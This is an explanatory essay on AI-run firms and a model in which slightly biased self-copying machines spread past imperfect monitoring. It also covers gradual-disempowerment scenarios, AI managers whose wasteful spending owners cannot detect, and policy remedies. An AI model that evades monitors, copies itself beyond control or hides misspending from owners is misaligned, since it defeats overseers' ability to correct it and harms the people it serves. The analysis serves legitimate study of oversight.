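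If nobody can tell the machines apart, they all sell at one price and get the same electricity. The mutant's line then grows by 20% per generation, while each normal machine only replaces itself. After ten generations, the mutant has about six times as many descendants as a normal machine.

In this case, only the equilibrium in the last row of the table can resist mutants. Each of the 300 machines gets a third of a unit of electricity, which is enough to make one copy and nothing else. A machine with a higher h can't make more copies, because there is no more output to use, and a machine with h below 1 dies out. Electricity and machines both have a price of zero, since neither helps make anything people want. People have no income, even though they own every firm and all the electricity.

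### Why small deviations spread

Real buyers would be between these extremes, able to judge a machine imperfectly by its past performance. In the model's third version, buyers see how many copies a machine's parent made, plus a random error between −a and a. Normal machines make one copy, so any reading from 1 − a to 1 + a looks normal.

Suppose buyers scrap every machine with an abnormal reading. A mutant's line then grows each generation by a factor of

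h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. This is h copies times the chance of passing for normal. The factor equals 1 when h = 1. Its rate of change as h rises is

G(1 + a − h) − h·g(1 + a − h),

where g is the probability density of the error. Ely and Szentes assume that g is continuous, so it has to fall to zero at the largest possible error. At h = 1 the first term is therefore 1 and the second is 0. A machine that makes very slightly more than one copy always gains.

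The table shows this for errors of up to 0.1, assuming that small errors are common and larger ones become steadily rarer.

| Extra copies | Chance that buyers notice | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.001 |

When the bias falls from 5% to 1%, the advantage falls to a fifth but the chance of detection falls to a twenty-fifth. Better monitoring therefore only reduces the bias of the mutants that succeed. Once slightly biased machines are normal, slightly more biased ones can presumably replace them. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable equilibrium is again the one in which people consume nothing, though they don't trace this path to it.

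Humans own the firms in the model from the start, but this doesn't prevent the first welfare theorem from failing. It fails here because prices can't reflect what buyers can't see, whoever owns the shares.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem shows that mutants spread, but not how fast. In the example, the most successful kind of mutant would need about 2,800 generations to grow from one machine in a million to half of all machines. If buyers' errors were ten times smaller, it would need about 276,000. A generation of factory robots might last years, so monitoring of this quality could protect people for thousands of years. But if the machines are programs that copy themselves every hour, 2,800 generations take less than four months.

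The distribution of the errors also matters. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would notice a 1% bias 5% of the time, and the mutant's line would shrink by about 4% per generation. The efficient economy could then survive imperfect monitoring. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming a continuous density. Their assumption is probably more realistic, because very large errors are usually rare, but it means the result doesn't hold for every kind of imperfect monitoring.

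Tyler Cowen discussed an earlier draft in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He welcomed having a formal model of such claims and suggested three changes, including dropping constant returns to scale, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. But in the example, the fixed supply of electricity already limits their number to 300. Mutants win by outgrowing normal machines, which they could still do if costs rose for both.

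Cowen also wanted richer contracts between people and machines, because people's only strategy in that draft seemed to be scrapping any mutant they detected. Scrapping is already the harshest penalty buyers can apply after a single reading, so more refined prices wouldn't do better, but a contract based on a long record might. The average of 100 readings from one line of machines typically has a tenth of the error of a single reading, which would expose most 1% biases. This requires trustworthy records of which machine descends from which, and smaller biases would still go unnoticed for longer.

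The third suggestion was to consider mutants that grow at the expense of other machines, not at the expense of people. The owners of the other machines would then have a reason to look for the mutants, but it isn't clear that people would end up with more to consume.

A simpler objection is that people can write software. In the final equilibrium, electricity is free and everyone badly needs goods. A programmer with one working h = 1 machine could supply those goods, and she would have good reason to keep copies of the machine instead of selling them. The model excludes this case by assuming that people can only buy machines with the software already installed.

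### Breeding machines

A human owner would be acting as a breeder, which is how Boudry and Friederich describe AI developers in *The Selfish Machine?*. They are responding to Hendrycks (2023), who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between countries will favour selfish AI systems. Natural selection in the minimal sense needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding has all three, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs because people don't breed from the ones that bite. They think the traits that spread depend on who controls reproduction.

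Markets can select for safety too. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated system can still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs. They also agree that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without supervision, or went "feral".

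By this standard, the machines in Ely and Szentes' model are only half domesticated, like house cats that people feed but that mostly choose their own mates. If owners also controlled reproduction, they could keep one copy of each machine and scrap the rest. The mutant with h = 1.2 would then have no advantage, even if nobody could read its software. This rule would be fairly easy to enforce for tractors but much harder for programs on rented servers.

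The comparison with dogs is less reassuring when biases are small. A breeder notices a dog that bites but might not notice litters that are 1% larger than usual. Ely and Szentes' mutants needn't be aggressive or deceptive, or want to survive, so selecting for docility wouldn't remove them.

Biologists have been arguing about this since April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on AI systems that can evolve. They compared efforts to control such systems with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Buyers who scrap the obvious mutants in the table above likewise leave the less obvious ones to multiply. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite experiments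 in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. They did, but they could easily see their mistakes. When a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous, growers had a good reason to stop planting it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry also argues that open markets don't remove human control just because many people choose which AI systems to copy. Thousands of farmers with different aims bred the crops of medieval Europe. But having more farmers wouldn't have helped if they had all missed the same problem.

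Developers still decide which AI models to train and release, so the breeder analogy seems to describe today's industry better than the model's self-copying machines do. The analogy would fit less well if firms let their AI systems choose, train and install their own successors.

### Owners who don't look

Most shareholders pay little attention to their companies. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) distinguished having an interest in a business from having power over it. When a child inherits a factory, the child has the interest and a guardian has the power. Means thought large companies were putting their shareholders in the child's position.

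Some people have controlled companies in which they owned very little. If someone owns just over half of a company, and that company owns just over half of another, they control both while owning only about a quarter of the second company's capital. Each further layer roughly halves the stake. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid of companies like this to control eight large railroads with combined assets of over $2 billion by investing less than $20 million. They owned a quarter of 1% of the capital of one railroad at the bottom of the pyramid.

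In other companies nobody held a large stake, so the managers had control by default. This became a central theme of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which Means wrote with the lawyer Adolf Berle. According to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*, Berle and Means saw shareholders as effectively passive, with no real power except to sell their shares.

Shareholders often have good reason to be passive. Suppose a million people each own $10,000 of a $10 billion company, and a better board would raise its value by 5%. Together they would gain $500 million, but each would gain only $500. If it costs $50,000 to find out what is wrong with the present board, no single shareholder will pay for it. Even a shareholder who knew would hardly ever decide the election with one vote in a million.

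Large American companies still pay out more than a trillion dollars a year, so separating ownership from control doesn't stop profit from reaching people. One reason is that activist investors and takeover bidders watch for waste, though they can spot it only if they understand the business well enough.

AI managers could make it much harder for human owners to oversee firms. Means wrote in 1931 that someone could conceivably control industrial wealth without any ownership interest in it, and an AI manager would fit that description well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to work too fast and at too large a scale for people to oversee closely. If an AI manager changes thousands of prices and contracts a day and the board meets once a month, the directors can review only summaries and a few samples. If the AI manager spent 1% too much on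 computing, the overspending would be hard to spot among normal changes in profit.

The owners may not want closer supervision. Suppose two delivery companies would each earn $10 on $100 of sales, but one spends $3 of that on people who check its AI manager's decisions, leaving $7 for its shareholders. Until something goes wrong, the other company looks like the better investment, and it can also afford to charge less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competitive pressure will lead firms to give AI systems more authority. Here, the pressure comes partly from human shareholders who want higher returns.

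### A production web

In a 2023 paper quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe where this might lead. In their scenario, companies automate their internal work to move faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually they form a "production web" that can supply all its own needs. The companies then have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being", because they don't need people as workers or customers, and they eventually become harmful.

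In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, on top of the risk from other causes. Critch thought this would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgment and doesn't come from a model.

Critch and Russell's phrase mentions production and consumption but not ownership. If people own the companies in the web and receive dividends, they have money to spend, and some firm will want to sell them food. A web with human shareholders is therefore not completely closed. How much the companies produce for people depends largely on how much they pay them.

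Suppose the web makes $1,000 billion of output a year and pays out $20 billion, so people can buy 2% of the output. If output grows by 30% a year while the managers raise payouts by only 5%, after ten years people can buy only about 0.24% of it. They would still be 63% richer than before if prices stayed the same. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but direct a shrinking part of the economy. They call it absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because automated companies have bid up land and energy prices by more than incomes have grown.

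Shareholders could prevent this by electing directors who pay out more, if they acted together and the new directors could make the AI managers obey.

### When the state needs people less

Shareholders also depend on the state to enforce their rights. Unlike a farmer who occupies her land, a shareholder has only an entry in a register, which is worth something because courts and police will act on it. Kulveit and colleagues, like the writers who warn of an "intelligence curse", doubt that states will keep serving people they no longer need, and they extend the argument to the state's need for human officials and soldiers.

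A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, since their families might be in it. An official can delay an unjust order or interpret it leniently. AI systems in these jobs might carry out the orders as given. They might also write laws too complicated for people to follow without AI, so a shareholder who lost her rights might not understand how it had happened.

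Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing automated companies and sharing the money would shift the problem to the state, because people would come to depend on it just as it stopped depending on them. Human ownership may not prevent this. Shareholders have their own income, but a government that no longer needed its people could cancel their shares as easily as their benefits.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures on companies, governments and culture to reinforce one another. For instance, automated companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying for weaker rules, then use those rules to grow. When people own the companies, the managers are spending the shareholders' money on this lobbying, though few shareholders would know it.

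According to the argument, a state treats its people well mainly because it needs them. This may be too simple, since laws, elections and habits could last long after the conditions that produced them have gone. But even Norway, with all its oil money, still needs its people's work, so there is no example yet of a state that hardly needs people at all.

### Could AI help the owners keep watch?

AI makes managers harder to follow, but it could also help owners follow them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep up with automated competitors. If a delegate could examine the $10 billion company for $5 instead of $50,000, each of the million shareholders could afford one. The delegates could also agree on how to vote, which would solve the problem that no single vote matters.

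Even in Ely and Szentes' model, better monitoring would give people more time to write new software or change the rules. When buyers' errors became ten times smaller in the example, the most successful mutants took about a hundred times as long to spread. Boudry expects docile AI systems to hunt down feral ones, much as antivirus software has kept computer viruses in check for decades without either side winning for good.

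The delegates would need monitoring too, because owners would judge them by imperfect signals and copy the ones that seemed to work. A delegate slightly too lenient with AI managers might be hard to tell from a good one, especially if both ran on the same model. Delegates from several competing developers would be less likely to share a bias.

Information is also of limited use to owners who can't act on it. The people in Ely and Szentes' model can unplug any machine, and their only difficulty is knowing which one to unplug. But Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a million other shareholders couldn't replace the board even if they all had perfect delegates.

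## Which measures could keep profits flowing to people?

Shareholders who can't replace a board can still ask their government to change the rules. It could restrict who may own a firm, push firms to pay out their profits, give more people shares, or tax capital and share the revenue. Governments have tried versions of all four, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

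### Rules on who may own a firm

A law could forbid AI systems to own shares, as Ohio's bill would. This would keep legal title with humans if an AI system tried to buy shares in its own name. It would not affect a foundation, a ring of companies or an LLC without members, because no AI system owns anything in those cases. To cover them, the law would have to require every company to ultimately have a human owner.

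American airlines already work under a rule like this, except that it requires citizens instead of humans. Citizens must hold at least 75% of an airline's votes, fill two thirds of its board seats, and actually control the company. In December 2006 the Department of Transportation provisionally refused to license Virgin America because it suspected that the British Virgin Group controlled the airline. Virgin America got its license the next year, after changing its financing and its board and agreeing to replace its chief executive. Officials can therefore investigate who actually controls a company when they have only a few dozen to examine, but the United States has more than 30 million companies, far too many to investigate this way.

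A cheaper measure is to require every company to name the people who ultimately own or control it. Governments list these people in beneficial ownership registers, which were created mainly to catch money launderers. Britain opened one in 2016 and let anyone search it. Two years later, the campaign group Global Witness found that it listed more than 4,000 owners under the age of two, and several hundred companies that appeared to control themselves through circular chains of ownership. At the time, the registrar had little power to question what companies filed. Parliament gave the registrar more power in 2023, and compulsory identity checks began in November 2025.

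The United States has mostly abandoned its beneficial ownership register. In August 2026 the Treasury permanently exempted American companies and citizens from reporting and said it would delete what they had already filed, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only companies formed abroad still have to report, according to the law firm Troutman. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to restore the rule and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Few officials had been able to use the register. Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* reports that the Treasury was handling requests from 22 federal agencies in August 2025 and largely paused that work in December.

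Even an accurate register might not reveal that a firm has no human owner. The American rule counted anyone who held a quarter of a company or had substantial control over it, so an ownerless company could truthfully name a hired officer who received none of the profit. A British company may state that it has no owner who meets the legal definition. Britain also requires every company to have at least one human director, but a director who signs whatever an AI system proposes would satisfy that rule. A stricter law would require each company to name the people entitled to its profits, and would deny registration to any company that could not.

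*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering the machines as well. Each AI agent or robot above a certain size would have a digital record of its legal owner, location, energy use and output, and the owner would owe any tax on the machine's work. The register would help a tax office that could find the agent, but it wouldn't help much with Fagan's automated newsletter, which keeps running after every trace of its owner has gone.

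### What restrictions could cost

A strict rule might drive AI-run businesses abroad, as Delaware's officials argue. A government can reduce this risk by tying the rule to something the business needs. Since 2022, for example, a foreign company that owns land in Britain has had to register its owners before it can sell the land. Syed and colleagues would similarly base taxes partly on where people use an AI system and where it earns revenue. A large market can impose such conditions more easily than a small one, because fewer firms can afford to leave.

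Restrictions could also deprive people of the benefits of trading with AI systems. If Nordhaus was right that innovators keep only about 2% of the value of their innovations, a ban that stopped an AI-owned firm from inventing something would hurt customers far more than it hurt the AI owner. But this holds only if no human-owned firm would have invented the same thing. People could own the firm and hire or rent the AI system, so the harm from a ban depends on whether AI systems work better when they own the firm.

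Salib and Goldstein think an AI system might have less reason to cooperate if it can't keep what it earns. That concern seems more relevant to systems with lasting goals of their own than to today's agents that run shops. A country could also let AI systems hold limited property, such as a deposit to cover damages, while still allowing only humans to own shares.

### A tax on profits that firms keep

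Human owners get no cash from a firm that never pays out. In 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt and Congress tried to get companies to pay out more by imposing a surtax on undistributed profits. The rate depended on the share of income a company kept.

| Part of income that the company kept | Tax rate on that part |
|---|---|
| First 10% | 7% |
| Next 10% | 12% |
| Next 20% | 17% |
| Next 20% | 22% |
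| Remaining 40% | 27% |

A company that earned $100 owed nothing if it paid out everything, $7.50 if it kept half, and $20.50 if it kept it all.

American companies paid about $4.5 billion in dividends in 1936, up from about $2.9 billion the year before. Profits were also recovering from the Depression, so the tax doesn't explain the whole increase. The economists William Christie and Vikram Nanda later found that share prices rose on average when Roosevelt proposed the tax, even though it could raise companies' tax bills. This fits Jensen's view that shareholders expect managers to waste some of the cash that companies keep.

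Businesses hated the tax and blamed it for the recession of 1937. They also complained that it hurt growing companies that couldn't easily borrow. Charles Calomiris and Glenn Hubbard found some support for the second complaint. Companies that kept their profits and paid the high rates tended to invest in line with their own cash flow, as one would expect if they had trouble raising money from outside. Congress cut the tax to almost nothing in 1938, and it expired at the end of 1939.

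A surtax on retained profits could be quite effective against a ring of companies such as Iwai's. Outside shareholders get all the profit if the companies pay everything out, but less than a third of it if they pay out half. A high enough surtax would therefore restore people's income even if the managers kept control. But if the outside shareholder were an AI system, the money would go to it instead.

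Lawmakers could instead require owners to spend a minimum amount. Trammell and Patel suggest such a rule for rich individuals, similar to the one for American foundations. They describe it as a rather clumsy 100% tax on saving above a certain level. For AI owners, the rule would have to define spending, because an AI owner could meet a simple minimum by buying computing power. Lawmakers might count only wages, gifts to people or purchases of consumer goods.

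### Funds that own shares for everyone

In 1976, Alaska's voters created a permanent fund that receives at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties. The fund held over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought more than three times as much.

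The fund could pay larger dividends. Alaska's legislature may withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value over recent years annually. With $89 billion in the fund, that would be around $6,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, but most of the money now pays for state government. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Residents have a strong political claim on the fund, but they don't have a property right like a shareholder's.

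Norway's much larger fund pays for public services instead of sending out checks. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which spreads its risk but gives it little control over any one company. It also generally can't buy shares in private companies, so it misses the early growth of start-ups. Both funds benefit people who own no shares themselves, whether or not they have jobs.

### Shares for children

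Individual accounts give people a claim on profits that is harder for politicians to cut. In July 2025 Congress created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children. The government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year, according to Trump Accounts' *The American Dream Starts Now*. The money goes into funds that track American shares.

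In June 2026, only about 39% of the children who qualified for the $1,000 had enrolled (InvestmentNews, *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups*). By October the government had automatically opened accounts for about 70 million children, though parents still have to claim them (Cirrone, 2026, *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children*). The accounts' total passed $9 billion by the start of December (White House, 2026, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*). Private donors have also promised large sums, including $6.25 billion from Michael and Susan Dell (White House, 2025, *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids*).

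The 70 million accounts hold $9 billion, or about $129 each. American listed companies are worth more than $50 trillion, so the accounts hold less than 0.02% of their value. A newborn's $1,000 would grow to about $3,380 by age 18 at a return of 7% a year. That is a useful start, but a 4% return on it would be only $135 a year. The accounts can't replace a wage unless the deposits become far larger.

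Human owners could also sell their stakes. Trammell and Patel suggest that an automated economy might need a limit on how fast people can spend their capital, because someone who spent it all would have no wage to rebuild it with. An opinion piece in The New Republic argues that displaced workers should own part of the machines that replaced them, because a dividend check can't restore the identity that came with work. A small holding in an index fund probably wouldn't restore it either.

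### Public stakes in AI firms

American politicians have recently become interested in having the government own shares in particular companies. The federal government has committed about $10 billion in exchange for shares, most of it in the chipmaker Intel, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. The table compares two existing arrangements with two proposals for AI firms. The size of the Intel investment comes from IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

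| Public stake | Claim on profit | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10% of the shares | Government votes with the board on most questions | $8.9 billion investment, 2025 |
| U.S. Steel | None | A "golden share" with vetoes over some decisions | In force since 2025 |
| OpenAI's idea | 5% | Not settled | Early talks, July 2026 |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Votes and board seats | Not law |

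Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that OpenAI hoped other AI companies would give up similar stakes, and that people might hold the shares through Trump Accounts. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join. The American Action Forum, a think tank, points out that a national fund to hold the shares would also need an act of Congress.

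Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced in June 2026, goes much further. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their equity into a public fund. Seven commissioners would vote the shares with a mandate to promote workers' welfare, public safety and several other goals. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

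The fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. For the fund to receive that much from its half of each company, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $700 billion in dividends. That is more than the $654 billion that all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in the year to June 2025, and Sanders admits that many AI firms don't yet make a profit. Share repurchases wouldn't help, because a shareholder who can't sell gets no cash from them.

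The threshold would also cause trouble, because a company with $199 million in AI sales would keep all its equity, but its shareholders would lose half the company if it signed another $1 million contract. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) adds that a huge number of businesses could count as AI companies. If the bill became law, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 if it doesn't pass.

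Supporters want the voting rights at least as much as the money. The scholars who proposed the equity tax write for the LPE Project that it should give the public a voice inside the largest AI firms. The American Action Forum objects that a government role in corporate governance would slow innovation. Both could be right, since a commission with the power to block harmful products could also block useful ones. None of these plans for AI firms had become law by early December 2026, though the children's accounts had.

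### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax has to be progressive because the biggest savers would still pull ahead under a flat one, and global because investors could otherwise build their next data center in another country.

Suppose two countries start with equal capital, then one raises its tax and investors put all their new money into the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. At a 30% return, it takes about a year and a half. Robot factories could also move to places with few people, or eventually to the open sea or space, where no country can tax them. Today's tax havens stay small partly because they have few workers. Trammell and Patel worry that an automated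 haven could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

Land can't move, so a government could tax it without driving it away. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and a tax can't take more than that without making them worthless to own.

Albrecht thinks a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as their wages matter, because people can avoid it by saving less. Suppose savers insist on a return of 4% after tax. If the government taxes returns at 20%, investment falls until capital is scarce enough to earn 5% before tax, which leaves savers with 4% again. In a textbook economy where capital always earns 40% of income, the effects per $100 of original output are as follows.

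| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100.00 | $86.20 |
| Wages | $60.00 | $51.70 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $6.90 |

Workers lose $8.30 in wages, so they end up poorer even if the government gives them all the revenue. A global agreement wouldn't change this, because savers would still save less.

The result depends heavily on how savers behave. An AI owner that reinvested everything regardless of its return would keep building machines after the tax, so the tax would fall on the owner rather than on wages. The objection also weakens once machines do nearly all the work, because few wages are left to lose. A capital tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel accept.

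Albrecht notes that governments could tax consumption instead. This works well if owners eventually buy houses and holidays, but an AI owner might buy only chips and power stations, which tax offices usually treat as investment. Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood find that a consumption tax could become the main source of revenue when human labor loses its value, but would fall short if AI systems used most of what the economy produces. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems themselves.

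Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a natural resource, such as fish. Taking too much now leaves less to grow. In an invented example, AI systems own K billion dollars of capital, which grows each year by

0.2K(1 − K/1000).

People should leave another dollar in place as long as it adds more to growth than the rate ρ at which they discount the future. The best amount to leave therefore satisfies

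0.2 − 0.0004K = ρ.

If ρ is 4%, people leave $400 billion in place and collect its growth of $48 billion a year. If ρ is 10%, they leave $250 billion and collect $37.5 billion a year. A higher ρ means a less patient society, which takes more at the start and gets less every year afterward. Either way, people must keep enough power over the AI systems to collect the money.

Syed and colleagues propose taxing the value that machines add to each task, at a rate that rises when the machines displace workers and falls when firms retrain them. This requires measuring who contributed what, an old problem raised by Alchian and Demsetz. If a crane and its operator lift $100 worth of steel, and neither can lift anything alone, removing either one loses the whole $100. An accountant can split the $100 evenly, but the firm's tax bill would then depend on a convention.

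### When the manager decides how much profit there is

All these measures largely accept the firm's accounts as reported. In the imaginary firm with $100 of sales, profit was $12 before tax and $10 after. Suppose an AI manager spends another $9 on computing that the firm doesn't need. Reported profit falls to $3 before tax and $2.50 after.

If the law bans AIs from owning shares, people own all the shares and are entitled to $2.50. A tax on retained profits might make the firm pay out the whole $2.50, and a public fund with half the shares would get $1.25 of it. Norway's 78% tax on oil profits would collect $2.34 from the $3, compared with $9.36 from the $12.

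A tax on the firm's capital is harder to escape this way, because the firm owes it even in a year without profit. A 2% tax on $80 in equity would raise $1.60. But somebody has to value the equity, and investors would pay less for a firm that kept spending its profits on computing.

A public fund with half the votes could help replace the board and dismiss the AI manager. But its commissioners would first have to discover that the $9 bought nothing useful, and they would see the same accounts as every other shareholder.
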